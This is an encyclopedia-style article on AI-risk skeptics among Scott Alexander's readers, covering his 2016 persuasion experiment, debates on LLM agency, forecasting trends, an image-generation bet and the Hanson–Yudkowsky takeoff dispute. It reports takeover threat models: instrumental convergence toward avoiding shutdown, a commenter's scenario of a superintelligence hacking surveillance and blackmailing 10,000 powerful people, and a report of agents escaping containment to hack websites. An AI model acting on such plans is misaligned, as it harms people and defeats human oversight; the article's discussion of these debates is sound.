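# AI risk skeptics and dissenters in the r/slatestarcodex and Astral Codex Ten community

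## The community, the case for AI risk and which steps readers doubted

Slate Star Codex was a blog about medicine, philosophy, politics and artificial intelligence by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He started it in February 2013 and took it down in June 2020 because, he said, a New York Times reporter meant to publish his full name ("Scott Alexander" is his first and middle names). He soon restored the posts, and in January 2021 he started a successor, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack. Alexander thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. Many of his readers have disputed this for more than a decade, both in the comments under his posts and on r/slatestarcodex, a separate forum (or "subreddit") on Reddit.

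The comment sections belong to Alexander, and in 2019 he was moderating more than 2,000 comments a week by himself. A reader created the subreddit, and Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019) that he "did not create and do not own" it. Six volunteers moderated it at the time, and he was an honorary moderator who occasionally removed spam. He listed it as "unofficial" in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 292*, and a reader who mostly uses the subreddit commented on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander almost never posts on the subreddit, though other people repost his articles. Until early 2019 the subreddit also had a huge weekly thread for political arguments. Strangers harassed Alexander over the thread, the moderators and a few others voted 5–4 to drop it, and its regulars moved to a new subreddit, r/TheMotte. One reason he wanted to end the thread was that he thought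 the blog could do more good on subjects like AI if it wasn't caught up in a harassment campaign.

The blog has about 125,000 Substack subscribers, according to Slime Mold Time Mold's *Meet the Meetups Czar*. For Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous reader downloaded nearly all of the comments from 2013 to 2025. There were roughly 1.8 million, written by about 24,500 people, some 40% of whom commented only once. Comment traffic peaked in April 2016 and then settled at 400 to 600 comments per post. It started lower on the new blog, at perhaps 300 to 400, and had recovered by 2024.

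### The argument that skeptics dispute

The case for AI risk (the danger that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity) has four steps. First, people build an AI with roughly human abilities. Second, that AI or a successor becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Third, the superintelligence is hostile or indifferent to people. Fourth, it wins when its plans conflict with theirs. A skeptic is someone who rejects or heavily discounts at least one step.

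The third step rests on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, because skill at achieving goals does not determine which goals to pursue. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is brilliant at increasing the number of paperclips in the universe and cares about nothing else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a system the same reasons to survive and gain resources. The paperclip AI has no ill will toward anyone, but it will make fewer paperclips if someone switches it off and more if it controls more factories. Peter, a commenter on Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, compared this to chess, where the aim is checkmate but a good player spends most of the game gaining material and good squares, with few moves that are obviously connected to the enemy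 king.

Alexander put numbers on his own version of the case in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gave even odds that AI would be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of AGI. He also gave even odds that within ten years of AGI the world would pass a "point of no return", after which people could not plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

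Alexander argues that an AI might want to eliminate humanity because humanlike values are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so an AI will probably end up with different values, and people who insist on their own will then be in its way. He weighed this against the friendliness of present large language models (AI systems trained first to predict text), which he called surprising. He put the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity at 20% given the safety work that companies now do, and said he would put it at 50% with only ordinary commercial incentives. If extermination does not happen, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's future is permanently stunted some other way, for instance by a regime with abhorrent values and an obedient AI. He still describes himself as more optimistic about controlling AI than the average person who thinks about AI safety.

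### What different skeptics reject

In 2016 Alexander ran an experiment on whether essays could change people's minds about AI risk. His three posts about it drew more than 700 blog comments, though a fair number were about video games. The commenters included all the main kinds of skeptic.

Some readers doubted that AI could become superintelligent. Dan Simon argued on Slate Star Codex that our everyday idea of intelligence is so close to our idea of a human being that the concept of "superintelligence" doesn't hold up under scrutiny. He compared the worry to "Yeti risk", saying that anyone who already believes in Yetis will naturally fear them in the Himalayas.

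Others granted that machines might become very clever but doubted that it would happen quickly. Deiseach, the most prolific commenter in the blogs' history, accepted in a comment on Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that AI, like anything else, could go wrong if people botch it at the start. But Deiseach mocked the idea that godlike AI would follow ten seconds after human-level AI. Another commenter, lofticries, thought research on intelligence might bring steeply diminishing returns, in which case people could see very clever machines coming.

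Readers disagreed most about danger. PGD found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if its only goal was paperclips and no rational appeal could sway it, which amounts to denying orthogonality. Susebron replied that "intelligence" in this debate means the ability to solve arbitrary problems quickly and efficiently. Refusing to call a paperclip maximizer intelligent doesn't change its ability to solve problems, which is the dangerous part. Susebron conceded that general intelligence might be "bunk", which would be a good reason not to worry.

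That reply answers PGD's point about the word but not Loquat's objection, in the same thread, to instrumental convergence. Loquat asked how an AI that a company had taught about manufacturing and allowed to order materials would get from there to stealing money, hacking other factories and manipulating people before anyone noticed. Matt M answered that the worry concerns general systems, which people would build because they research widely and find ideas no human would. Unsatisfied, Loquat asked why anyone would teach a machine everything from metallurgy to psychology and then give it one narrow task. Another commenter, realitychemist, said nobody expects that, and that the paperclips are a simplified example of how the best solution to a problem seldom respects human values. Adding more goals, realitychemist said, does not help unless some of them protect people.

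A month later, Robert L raised a different doubt in a comment on Alexander's *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*. He wrote that humans got their hostility from evolution, and asked why an AI would develop it. He was more afraid of a hostile great power that owned an AI. Shieldfoss answered that every living thing takes resources ruthlessly, with or without malice, and that a snake is dangerous to a mouse even though people would not necessarily call it hostile.

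A reader could also accept the danger but reject the proposed remedy. Peter, who made the chess analogy, complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, was too fixated on proving theorems. Another commenter thought that the AI lab OpenAI was making the world safer, but pointed out that anyone who feared a very rapid takeoff should think the opposite.

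Finally, some readers doubted the motives of people worried about AI risk. Bugmaster found the experiment itself unsettling and suspected the AI-risk movement of drifting from argument toward something like religion. Deiseach, whose views are hard to categorize, thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the book *Superintelligence*, was mostly excited about uploading human minds and needed a "Fairy Godmother AI" to make it possible.

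### The 2016 persuasion experiment

Alexander had been drafting an essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether it was better than existing essays. He invited everyone to take part, especially people who thought the topic was stupid, and about 3,600 people took part.

Each participant read one of five essays, according to the last digit of their date of birth. Digits 0 and 1 got *The AI Revolution* from the blog Wait But Why; 2 and 3 got a draft of Alexander's own *Superintelligence FAQ*; 4 and 5 got Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI*; 6 and 7 got Michael Cohen's *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*; and 8 and 9 got a placebo, an essay by Sean Carroll on whether the universe is a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67% of readers had no idea who wrote theirs. Seventy percent said they finished the essay.

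Everyone then rated several questions from 1 to 10. About half the participants, split by surname, had also answered before reading, so that Alexander could check whether people were anchoring on their earlier answers, which they did not seem to be. His main measure, chosen in advance, was the question "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" The average answer rose by 0.5 points. He found no significant difference among the four AI essays, but he did find a significant difference between those essays and the placebo. Among people who knew only a little about the subject, the average rose by 0.8 points, which he did not think was very different.

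He also asked about the steps of the argument one at a time. These are the average ratings he reported on Slate Star Codex:

| How likely is it that… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
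| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

All the changes except the zero were statistically significant. Alexander called human-level AI this century and fast takeoff (a jump to superintelligence within about a year) the "weak links" because they had the lowest ratings. The midpoint of the 1-to-10 scale is 5.5, so readers initially leaned slightly toward believing the first and toward doubting the second. He found this "kind of encouraging", since the argument doesn't strictly depend on either. An AI that arrives in 2110 and takes twenty years to become superintelligent could still be lethal. He had expected more resistance to the idea that AI would eventually become superintelligent, or that people would lose a war with it.

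The one-year question was an imperfect measure of belief in fast takeoff. The commenter alexmennen gave it a low rating but thought fast takeoff likely, reasoning that the explosive phase might begin only some way above human level.

Dividing these ratings by ten and multiplying them does not give an estimate of the chance of doom, because the scale was not marked in probabilities. With the "after" figures and the 30-year version of the second step, the result would be 0.59 × 0.73 × 0.68 × 0.71, or about 21%. Alexander had marked the ends of the scale "Very unlikely" and "Very likely", and the commenter switchnode asked whether a 1 meant 14%, 1% or 0.01%. This matters because 15 to 20 percent of people had chosen a 1 or a 10 on the questions switchnode checked. Gazeboist, who admitted to a personal fondness for the numbers 3 and 7, did not know what being "3" concerned meant.

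The calculation would have been wrong even if the answers had been real probabilities, because multiplying the average answers does not give the average of each reader's own product. If half the readers put 90% on each of two steps and the other half put 10% on each, the averages multiply to 25%, but the average reader's probability for both steps together is 41%. The hostility question, which Robert L quoted in full, was also about how likely conflict with human interests would be "given no particular efforts to avert this", so someone who trusted researchers to make those efforts could answer 10 without being worried.

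A month later Alexander invited the participants back, and 2,347 returned. Average concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, so he estimated that roughly two thirds of the effect had lasted. All four essay groups still scored significantly higher than the placebo group. He concluded that there "might be a modest but useful effect" from trying to persuade people.

Commenters strongly challenged this result. Danielfrank wondered whether the people who dropped out were the unconvinced ones. Alexander answered that the rise had happened within the first sitting, before anyone could drop out. That resolves the objection to the 0.5 rise, but not necessarily to the finding that two thirds of it lasted, because the follow-up would overstate that share if unconvinced readers were less likely to return.

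The commenter suntzuanime objected that participants could tell the placebo from the real thing and might simply have been polite, especially to an author they liked, and asked whether the result would replicate "if someone less beloved than you tried to run it". Alexander replied that many placebo readers had been honestly puzzled about what the essay had to do with AI, and that half the sample had no earlier answer to raise. Suntzuanime pointed out that a polite reader could be generous without having an earlier answer. Some people did see through the placebo. One of them, flockoflambs, said it was "really obvious" and so repeated the earlier answers as well as memory allowed. Anyone who did that made the placebo group's views look more stable than they were. Another placebo reader, Marie, thought Carroll's essay had given her a new reason to doubt that humans could build human-level AI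 at all, so the placebo was not quite inert.

PedroS counted about 62 to 64 percent of each AI essay's readers as persuaded, compared with 50 percent of the placebo's readers. If half the people who read about simulated universes also moved toward concern, a good part of the movement cannot have come from arguments about AI. Thecommexokid had asked for a group that read nothing, which would have shown how far answers drift when people answer the same questions twice. Salem thought four quite different essays had the same effect because the arguments hardly mattered, and any long essay on AI risk brings the subject to mind. The placebo cannot rule that out, since it was not about AI risk. The experiment supports the fairly small claim that reading one of these essays left people somewhat more willing to say they were concerned.

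### Commenters and readers

The ratings came from a few thousand people, whereas arguments in a comment section come from whoever chooses to post, and a few people post very often. By Astral Codex Ten's count, Deiseach had written 20,685 comments, more than one in every hundred over twelve years and nearly twice as many as Alexander. She describes herself as "very hard to persuade about AI risk". A regular reader of the comments will therefore have seen one person's doubts many times.

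Alexander ran into the same problem with crime. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), he wrote that the comments under any post about crime seemed full of people demanding "MAXIMUM TOUGHNESS". But in his survey, which 5,975 readers filled in, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less for someone caught ten times. Most also chose to leave homeless encampments alone and arrest only people who harassed others, or at most to institutionalize those who seemed mentally ill as well. Alexander suggested that commenters and survey takers might disagree less than it appears, because commenters were perhaps arguing about the second-best policy, for cases where the obviously right one is impractical. Even so, the comments were a poor guide to the survey results, and a thread full of AI skeptics (or of frightened people) is equally poor evidence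 of what most readers think. The survey takers are also volunteers, and they number fewer than one in twenty of the blog's present subscribers.

None of these figures describe r/slatestarcodex, whose users overlap with the blog's readers to an unknown extent. By 2019 many people took the subreddit's political thread to be heavily right-wing, but in Alexander's reader survey that year, 51% of respondents who took part in the thread placed themselves left of center.

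## Doubts about what language models can do

Readers who doubt that AI will ever match people often see no path to it in the systems of their day. In a 2021 post, Alexander criticized the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wanted people to worry about the harm existing AI does instead of a future superintelligence. Alexander compared this to arguing that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already causing wildfires.

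Eugene Norman thought the comparison between AI risk and climate change failed. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, he argued that future climate change would be more of what is already happening, whereas nobody knows that narrow AI (AI that does one kind of task) leads to superintelligence. He was sure that it doesn't, because "there's no becoming self aware in the algorithms".

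Alexander replied that he had no idea what self-awareness is and didn't see why it mattered, since computers without it already beat people at chess, Go and StarCraft. He borrowed computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a computer can think is like asking whether a submarine can swim. Alexander wrote that even if you proved from the blueprints that nothing in the engine swims, the submarine could still fire its missiles at you.

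But submarines already exist, and the reply doesn't explain how anyone would get from a program that plays Go to one that can do everything.

 

A commenter in the same Astral Codex Ten discussion pressed that question with an analogy. A Stone Age man stacks some rocks and then has a vision of the Burj Dubai, the skyscraper now called the Burj Khalifa. He may conclude that he needs many more rocks, but rock is too weak to be piled into that shape. He really needs metallurgy, which seems to have nothing to do with towers. The commenter added that the man might be right to worry about the dangers of high-rise buildings, but couldn't do anything useful about them yet.

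One reader answered that not building the thing is a known precaution. Another replied that this assumes stacking rocks is the way to build it. A third pointed to evolution, which made small changes to animal brains for millions of years and then accidentally produced minds that can design a wheelbarrow in a day. Someone who had only seen evolution, this reader argued, would have laughed at the idea. A skeptic accepted the example but argued that if breakthroughs are that unpredictable, nobody should extrapolate from current research to superintelligence between 2030 and 2050.

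Alexander did think the path was fairly straight. He wrote that a formula that scores prisoners for parole will never play chess, but a program that learns is different. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and the same program then learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, though it could not have learned to design rockets. He expected later programs to learn ever wider classes of task. Human brains are much like rat brains but bigger, which suggested to him that a large enough "blob of learning-ability" might be most of what intelligence takes. But he found human motivation and attention confusing, and thought they were the part most likely to need a real breakthrough.

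### Whether a language model can be an agent

Four years later, *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer* (2025), a post on the personal blog Deep Dish, built a case against AI doom on roughly that exception. The blogger had worried about superintelligence since reading Bostrom's book around 2016. The blogger thought LLMs were very intelligent, in the sense that they can solve a broad range of problems, but did not think they were agents, meaning things that pursue goals of their own. A pocket calculator solves problems but has no goals, whereas an amoeba works to keep itself alive even though it is barely smarter than a rock.

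On this view, an agent predicts what its condition should be and acts to make the prediction true. If your blood pressure is too high, for example, your body relaxes your blood vessels to lower it. An LLM has nothing like blood pressure to regulate, its mistakes don't threaten its existence, and its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed while people use it. The blogger later listed three minimum requirements for an agent: a standing reward signal, a persistent state in which to pursue objectives, and a way to act on the world to bring it closer to what the agent wants.

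AI companies hoped to supply what was missing through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns rewards. The blogger expected this to work best where rewards are dense and clear. A model learning to predict text gets a signal at every word, and a win at chess is unambiguous, but nobody can score a novel that way. So the blogger expected superb tools for some jobs, and perhaps "quasi-agents", but no general agent.

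Several of the best replies came from r/slatestarcodex, and the blogger answered them in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. The user mirrortruth said that companies had started with mathematics and code because answers there are easy to check, and would extend the method once they saw the gains. thomas_mk argued that strong enough reinforcement learning will select for agency and creativity because they help solve problems, which is also why they evolved in humans.

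The blogger was unconvinced because AlphaZero could play itself a billion times and score every game, while almost nothing in real life can be practiced and scored that way. In tests, AI agents could finish hour-long tasks about half the time, but they struggled to order a burrito. Ben Chugg, a podcaster and friend of the blogger, added that although some neural network can approximate any given function, that network might have to be enormous, and training might not find it.

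Another reply came from Missing_Minus, who wrote on the subreddit that an AI needs no survival instinct, because instrumental convergence gives it a reason to stay switched on anyway. The blogger accepted this but said that it only applies to something that already has goals. That is correct, so the argument that matters is thomas_mk's, which is about where goals would come from.

The blogger had granted that LLMs can imitate agents. Ali Afroz replied in a Substack comment that if the imitation is good enough, it makes no difference to anyone's safety whether the goals are really the AI's own. This is the same argument as Alexander's submarine comparison, and it works better here. Two of the three requirements also look like ordinary engineering, since a program can save its notes and reread them, and people can let it run commands.

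The blogger ended up calling the account of agency a "strong hunch" and admitted having no proof that AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath. They also conceded that thinking extremely fast would be a big advantage, even for an AI that had to test its ideas in the physical world. The blogger still did not see LLMs as a path to AGI, but had on balance moved slightly closer to the doomers.

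### Whether progress will level off

Skeptics can also argue, without relying on claims about agency, that improvement will slow down. Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that steepens and then flattens. Alexander responded to this argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He agreed that every exponential must eventually flatten, but said that people are bad at guessing when. For years, United Nations forecasters kept wrongly expecting falling birth rates to steady, and energy forecasters kept wrongly expecting solar power to stop accelerating.

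Alexander's favorite example was about AI. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR had found that this "time horizon" had doubled every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the same data and found that growth had already passed its steepest point, on June 6, 2025. Alexander reported that the next model released did not follow that curve.

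They had claimed less than he implied. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. Their sigmoid had a much smaller error than METR's exponential, but they warned that the comparison wasn't fair. METR had fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two. They had fitted the sigmoid to the raw times, so the longest times dominated the fit.

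Ge and colleagues offered a second model, in which an LLM's ability is the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning step by step. Each part follows its own sigmoid, so overall ability can keep rising for a while after one part flattens, but it can't rise forever without a new breakthrough. This model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026, so a single new LLM early that year could be evidence against the simple sigmoid but would be little evidence against this model.

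Alexander proposed that someone who has no idea what drives the trend use Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He dated the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old, and put the chance of its ending within two more years at 22%. This comes from a formula in which a trend that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more, which here is 7/9, or about 78%.

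The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, it was about 20 months old by the time of Alexander's argument, and the same formula gives a 55% chance that it changes within two years, although the change could be a speedup. Alexander also selected examples of failed forecasts, though he mentions the airspeed record, which did flatten, at about 3,500 km/h. His argument shows that no one should be confident that progress will stop soon, but it gives no reason to be confident that it won't, since a 22% chance of a change within two years is not small.

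He asked people who predict a ceiling to explain what would cause it. One reader had already tried in the Astral Codex Ten comments of July 2025, arguing that an AI trained on the internet has a "hard cap" because the real world is far more complex than anything people write about it. Another asked for the least impressive thing such an AI would never do. The discussion settled on baking a cake like a commercial bakery's, supposedly because bakeries use something that published recipes leave out. The questioner offered 70% odds that within two years, novices advised by an AI would bake as well as novices advised by a professional. Others pointed out that companies no longer train their models only to predict internet text, so a cap on that kind of AI might not apply to these models.

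### The image-generation bet

Alexander has bet money on one claim about the limits of AI. In June 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw everything in a prompt but often combined the elements wrongly, such as by putting the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Alexander expected "a few months of future research" to fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought the failure showed that such systems have no internal model of the world, and that truly solving it might be as hard as building human-level AI.

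They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

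The best image generator of June 1, 2025 would get ten tries at each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail.

Alexander announced that he had won the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not generate people, so he had substituted robots, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a data-labeling company, had his staff check the pictures. They passed only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, and the robot did not look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim.

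| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Chen's team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Forecasters were also too optimistic. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023, and none did. Imagen 3 may have been good enough by late 2024. A tester counted four passes in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, but Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling and let the bet continue. Then GPT-4o passed all five on the first try, and Gwern, a writer whom both sides had accepted as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander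 recounted the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly and made each announcement without consulting him. Alexander agreed that this was bad behavior and apologized in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

The bet's outcome refuted the prediction that image generators would make almost no progress on such prompts in three years, but one reader calculated that winning required only three correct pictures out of fifty, or 6%. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, accepted the win but objected that companies could have trained their models on the prompts, which had been public for years. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in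 a row.

Training is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Alexander found that GPT-4o did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus also reported that it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds up a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But the model does fail on harder prompts, including Alexander's own request for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison.

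The bet also did not settle how the improvement would come about. Vitor's side had expected it to require a new kind of system. One reader thought the main advance in GPT-4o was that a single model handled both text and pictures, whereas in earlier products an LLM wrote prompts for a separate image generator. Whether that counts as a new kind of system or a better version of the old one is a matter of taste, but the improvement took three years rather than a few months.

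### The results of 2026

Of these doubts, the expectation that progress would soon level off has proved the least accurate. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best METR time horizon for software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called her guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough.

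In October, Benjamin Todd (2026) graded 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had been more bullish than most, but had expected AI to score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems with answers that a computer can check. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

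A test score must flatten as it nears 100%, so FrontierMath can't show whether progress in general is slowing. Unsolved problems are a better guide, since nobody knows the answers yet. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize) was about 2054. Todd, who had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027, wrote that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

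Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* records a median prediction of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%.

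The evidence on the doubts about agency is mixed. The Deep Dish blogger expected AI to excel at mathematics and code, so its success there doesn't refute the argument about rewards. That success is harder to reconcile with the blogger's claim that LLMs cannot create new explanatory knowledge. On behavior, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled that skeptics once said they would worry when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and wrote that this had now happened. He complained that some skeptics respond to each event by naming another that would really change their minds. An agent that escapes may still have nothing at stake in the blogger's sense, but Afroz argued that this makes it no safer.

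Todd credits the recent progress to training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that turns them into agents. Only the first is much like the Stone Age man piling up rocks, so the commenter has a fair point that progress took more than a bigger pile. But the Stone Age man was thousands of years away from steel, while the other three arrived within a few years and built on the same kind of model.

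Some skeptics changed their minds well before these results. Sarah Constantin wrote *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* in April 2023, and the Deep Dish blogger credits that essay with starting an interest in agency. Constantin has her own blog, and her direct link to Alexander's readers is fairly loose. She planned to attend LessOnline and Manifest, two gatherings popular with the bloggers and forecasters around them. In a later post, *Rethinking AI*, she wrote that she no longer stood by the essay. She had doubted that AI was on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special, but now thought the industry would sooner or later build minds as fully intelligent as ours.

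She changed her mind mostly because investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into robot companies. She had assumed that nobody would pay to train robots with AI, or fund researchers with unfashionable ideas. She still thought that an AI would have to experiment on the physical world to master it, and that the models of the time lacked the agency to protect themselves and gather resources. She was still not emotionally worried about AI killing everyone, but she said she did not know what to expect once AGI exists.

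## Doubts about rapid takeoff and economic disruption

People who expect AGI can still doubt that it would quickly surpass everyone else or transform the economy. Fast takeoff was one of the "weak links" that Alexander found in his readers' 2016 ratings. The economist Robin Hanson had made the best-known case against it in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI. MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

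### Hanson's argument

Some tools can be used to improve one another in a loop. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to find an unusually good loop, keep the improvements to itself and continue until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three such loops in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

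Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The project looked like a prime candidate for a runaway loop, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools require not just a few key ideas but also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do better.

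Hanson also thought that knowledge leaks to rivals. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all of its competitors, but the winners in the shifts to farming and industry gained a much smaller lead. He argued that this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of things that let one competitor pull ahead, but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. A better mouse makes a programmer slightly faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves AI design improves the designer. Yudkowsky thought this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and didn't see that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

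So far, advances in LLMs have spread between developers much as Hanson would expect. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that anyone with a bit of money can build a model close to the best, even though the best ones keep getting more expensive. METR's time horizons have also risen along a fairly steady trend. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, and people did that work for most of this period.

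Hanson's forecast of when AI will arrive looks worse. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records him saying that AI was probably at least a century away and that the current boom did not seem different from earlier ones. Even if he is badly wrong about that, he could still be right that progress comes in small pieces.

In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson (2023) put the chance that a single AI secretly improves itself and takes over at much less than 1%. He argued that this would require three things that are each rare and even rarer together: a very sudden advance, in a technology that improves abilities broadly, which one project keeps secret for a long time. He also doubted that capable AIs naturally become agents, or that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI would miss a radical change in its goals.

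Listing improbable assumptions like this only weakens a scenario that requires all of them. LLMs already look like a technology that improves abilities broadly, and several companies advancing openly could still lose control of their systems. To argue against that danger, Hanson has to rely on his doubts about agency and on the owners' vigilance.

In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) also argued against worrying yet because people usually work out how to control something once they have a concrete example. He wrote that nobody in the year 1000 could have thought usefully about controlling cars. His argument is reasonable if AI improves gradually, because people can learn from weak systems before strong ones arrive. If takeoff is fast, a catastrophe may come in the same year as the first concrete example.

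Hanson still expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, and thinks the planet's future rulers are unlikely to be much like us. He regards much of the fear of AI as fear of descendants with different values, and Hanson (2026) discussed a related theme in a September post, "Don't Other AIs". But people whose values differ from their grandparents' do not normally kill them. Someone could accept Hanson's view of the distant future and still object to an AI that kills people who are alive now.

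### Gradual takeoff and the limits of persuasion

Yudkowsky later had a similar dispute with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which Alexander covered on Astral Codex Ten in 2022. Christiano expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought AI might have little effect on the economy until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, roughly six times the usual rate of recent decades.

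Another Astral Codex Ten thread discussed researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI gradually takes over the work of making AI. Alexander imagined that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, did 1% of that work. One commenter asked whether anyone at an AI company could confirm that Codex was used this way at all. Another thought AI had done the easy part and that "the really hard part is what's left", as Tesla was finding out. In June 2026, a reader mentioned in passing that AI was writing more than 90% of code.

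Readers discussing *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten argued about how a superintelligence would turn its intelligence into power. One thought people would resist its persuasion because humans have spent 300,000 years evolving to distrust shamans and leaders. Another replied that it might not need to persuade anyone, since it could hack surveillance systems, comb through financial records and blackmail each of the 10,000 most powerful people in the United States. Another doubt was that, even after a takeover, any new ruler would still need an administration full of humans with bad incentives.

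The blackmail plan avoids the problem of resistance to persuasion, but it assumes that 10,000 powerful people would each give in without talking to one another. The point about administration depends on the assumption that humans would have to run it.

### Waiting for experiments

The small insights Hanson describes take time partly because people have to try things out. Suppose researchers on a ten-year project spend four years thinking and six waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over six years, unless it also found a way to run fewer or quicker experiments. Factories, courts and regulators can cause similar delays.

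Skeptics usually cite medicine as an example. Marginal Revolution (2026), an economics blog, published an argument that AI will probably design better drug candidates, but this alone won't produce an abundance of treatments. Scientists already have good ways to test osteoporosis drugs before giving them to people, yet the high cost of human trials still deters investors.

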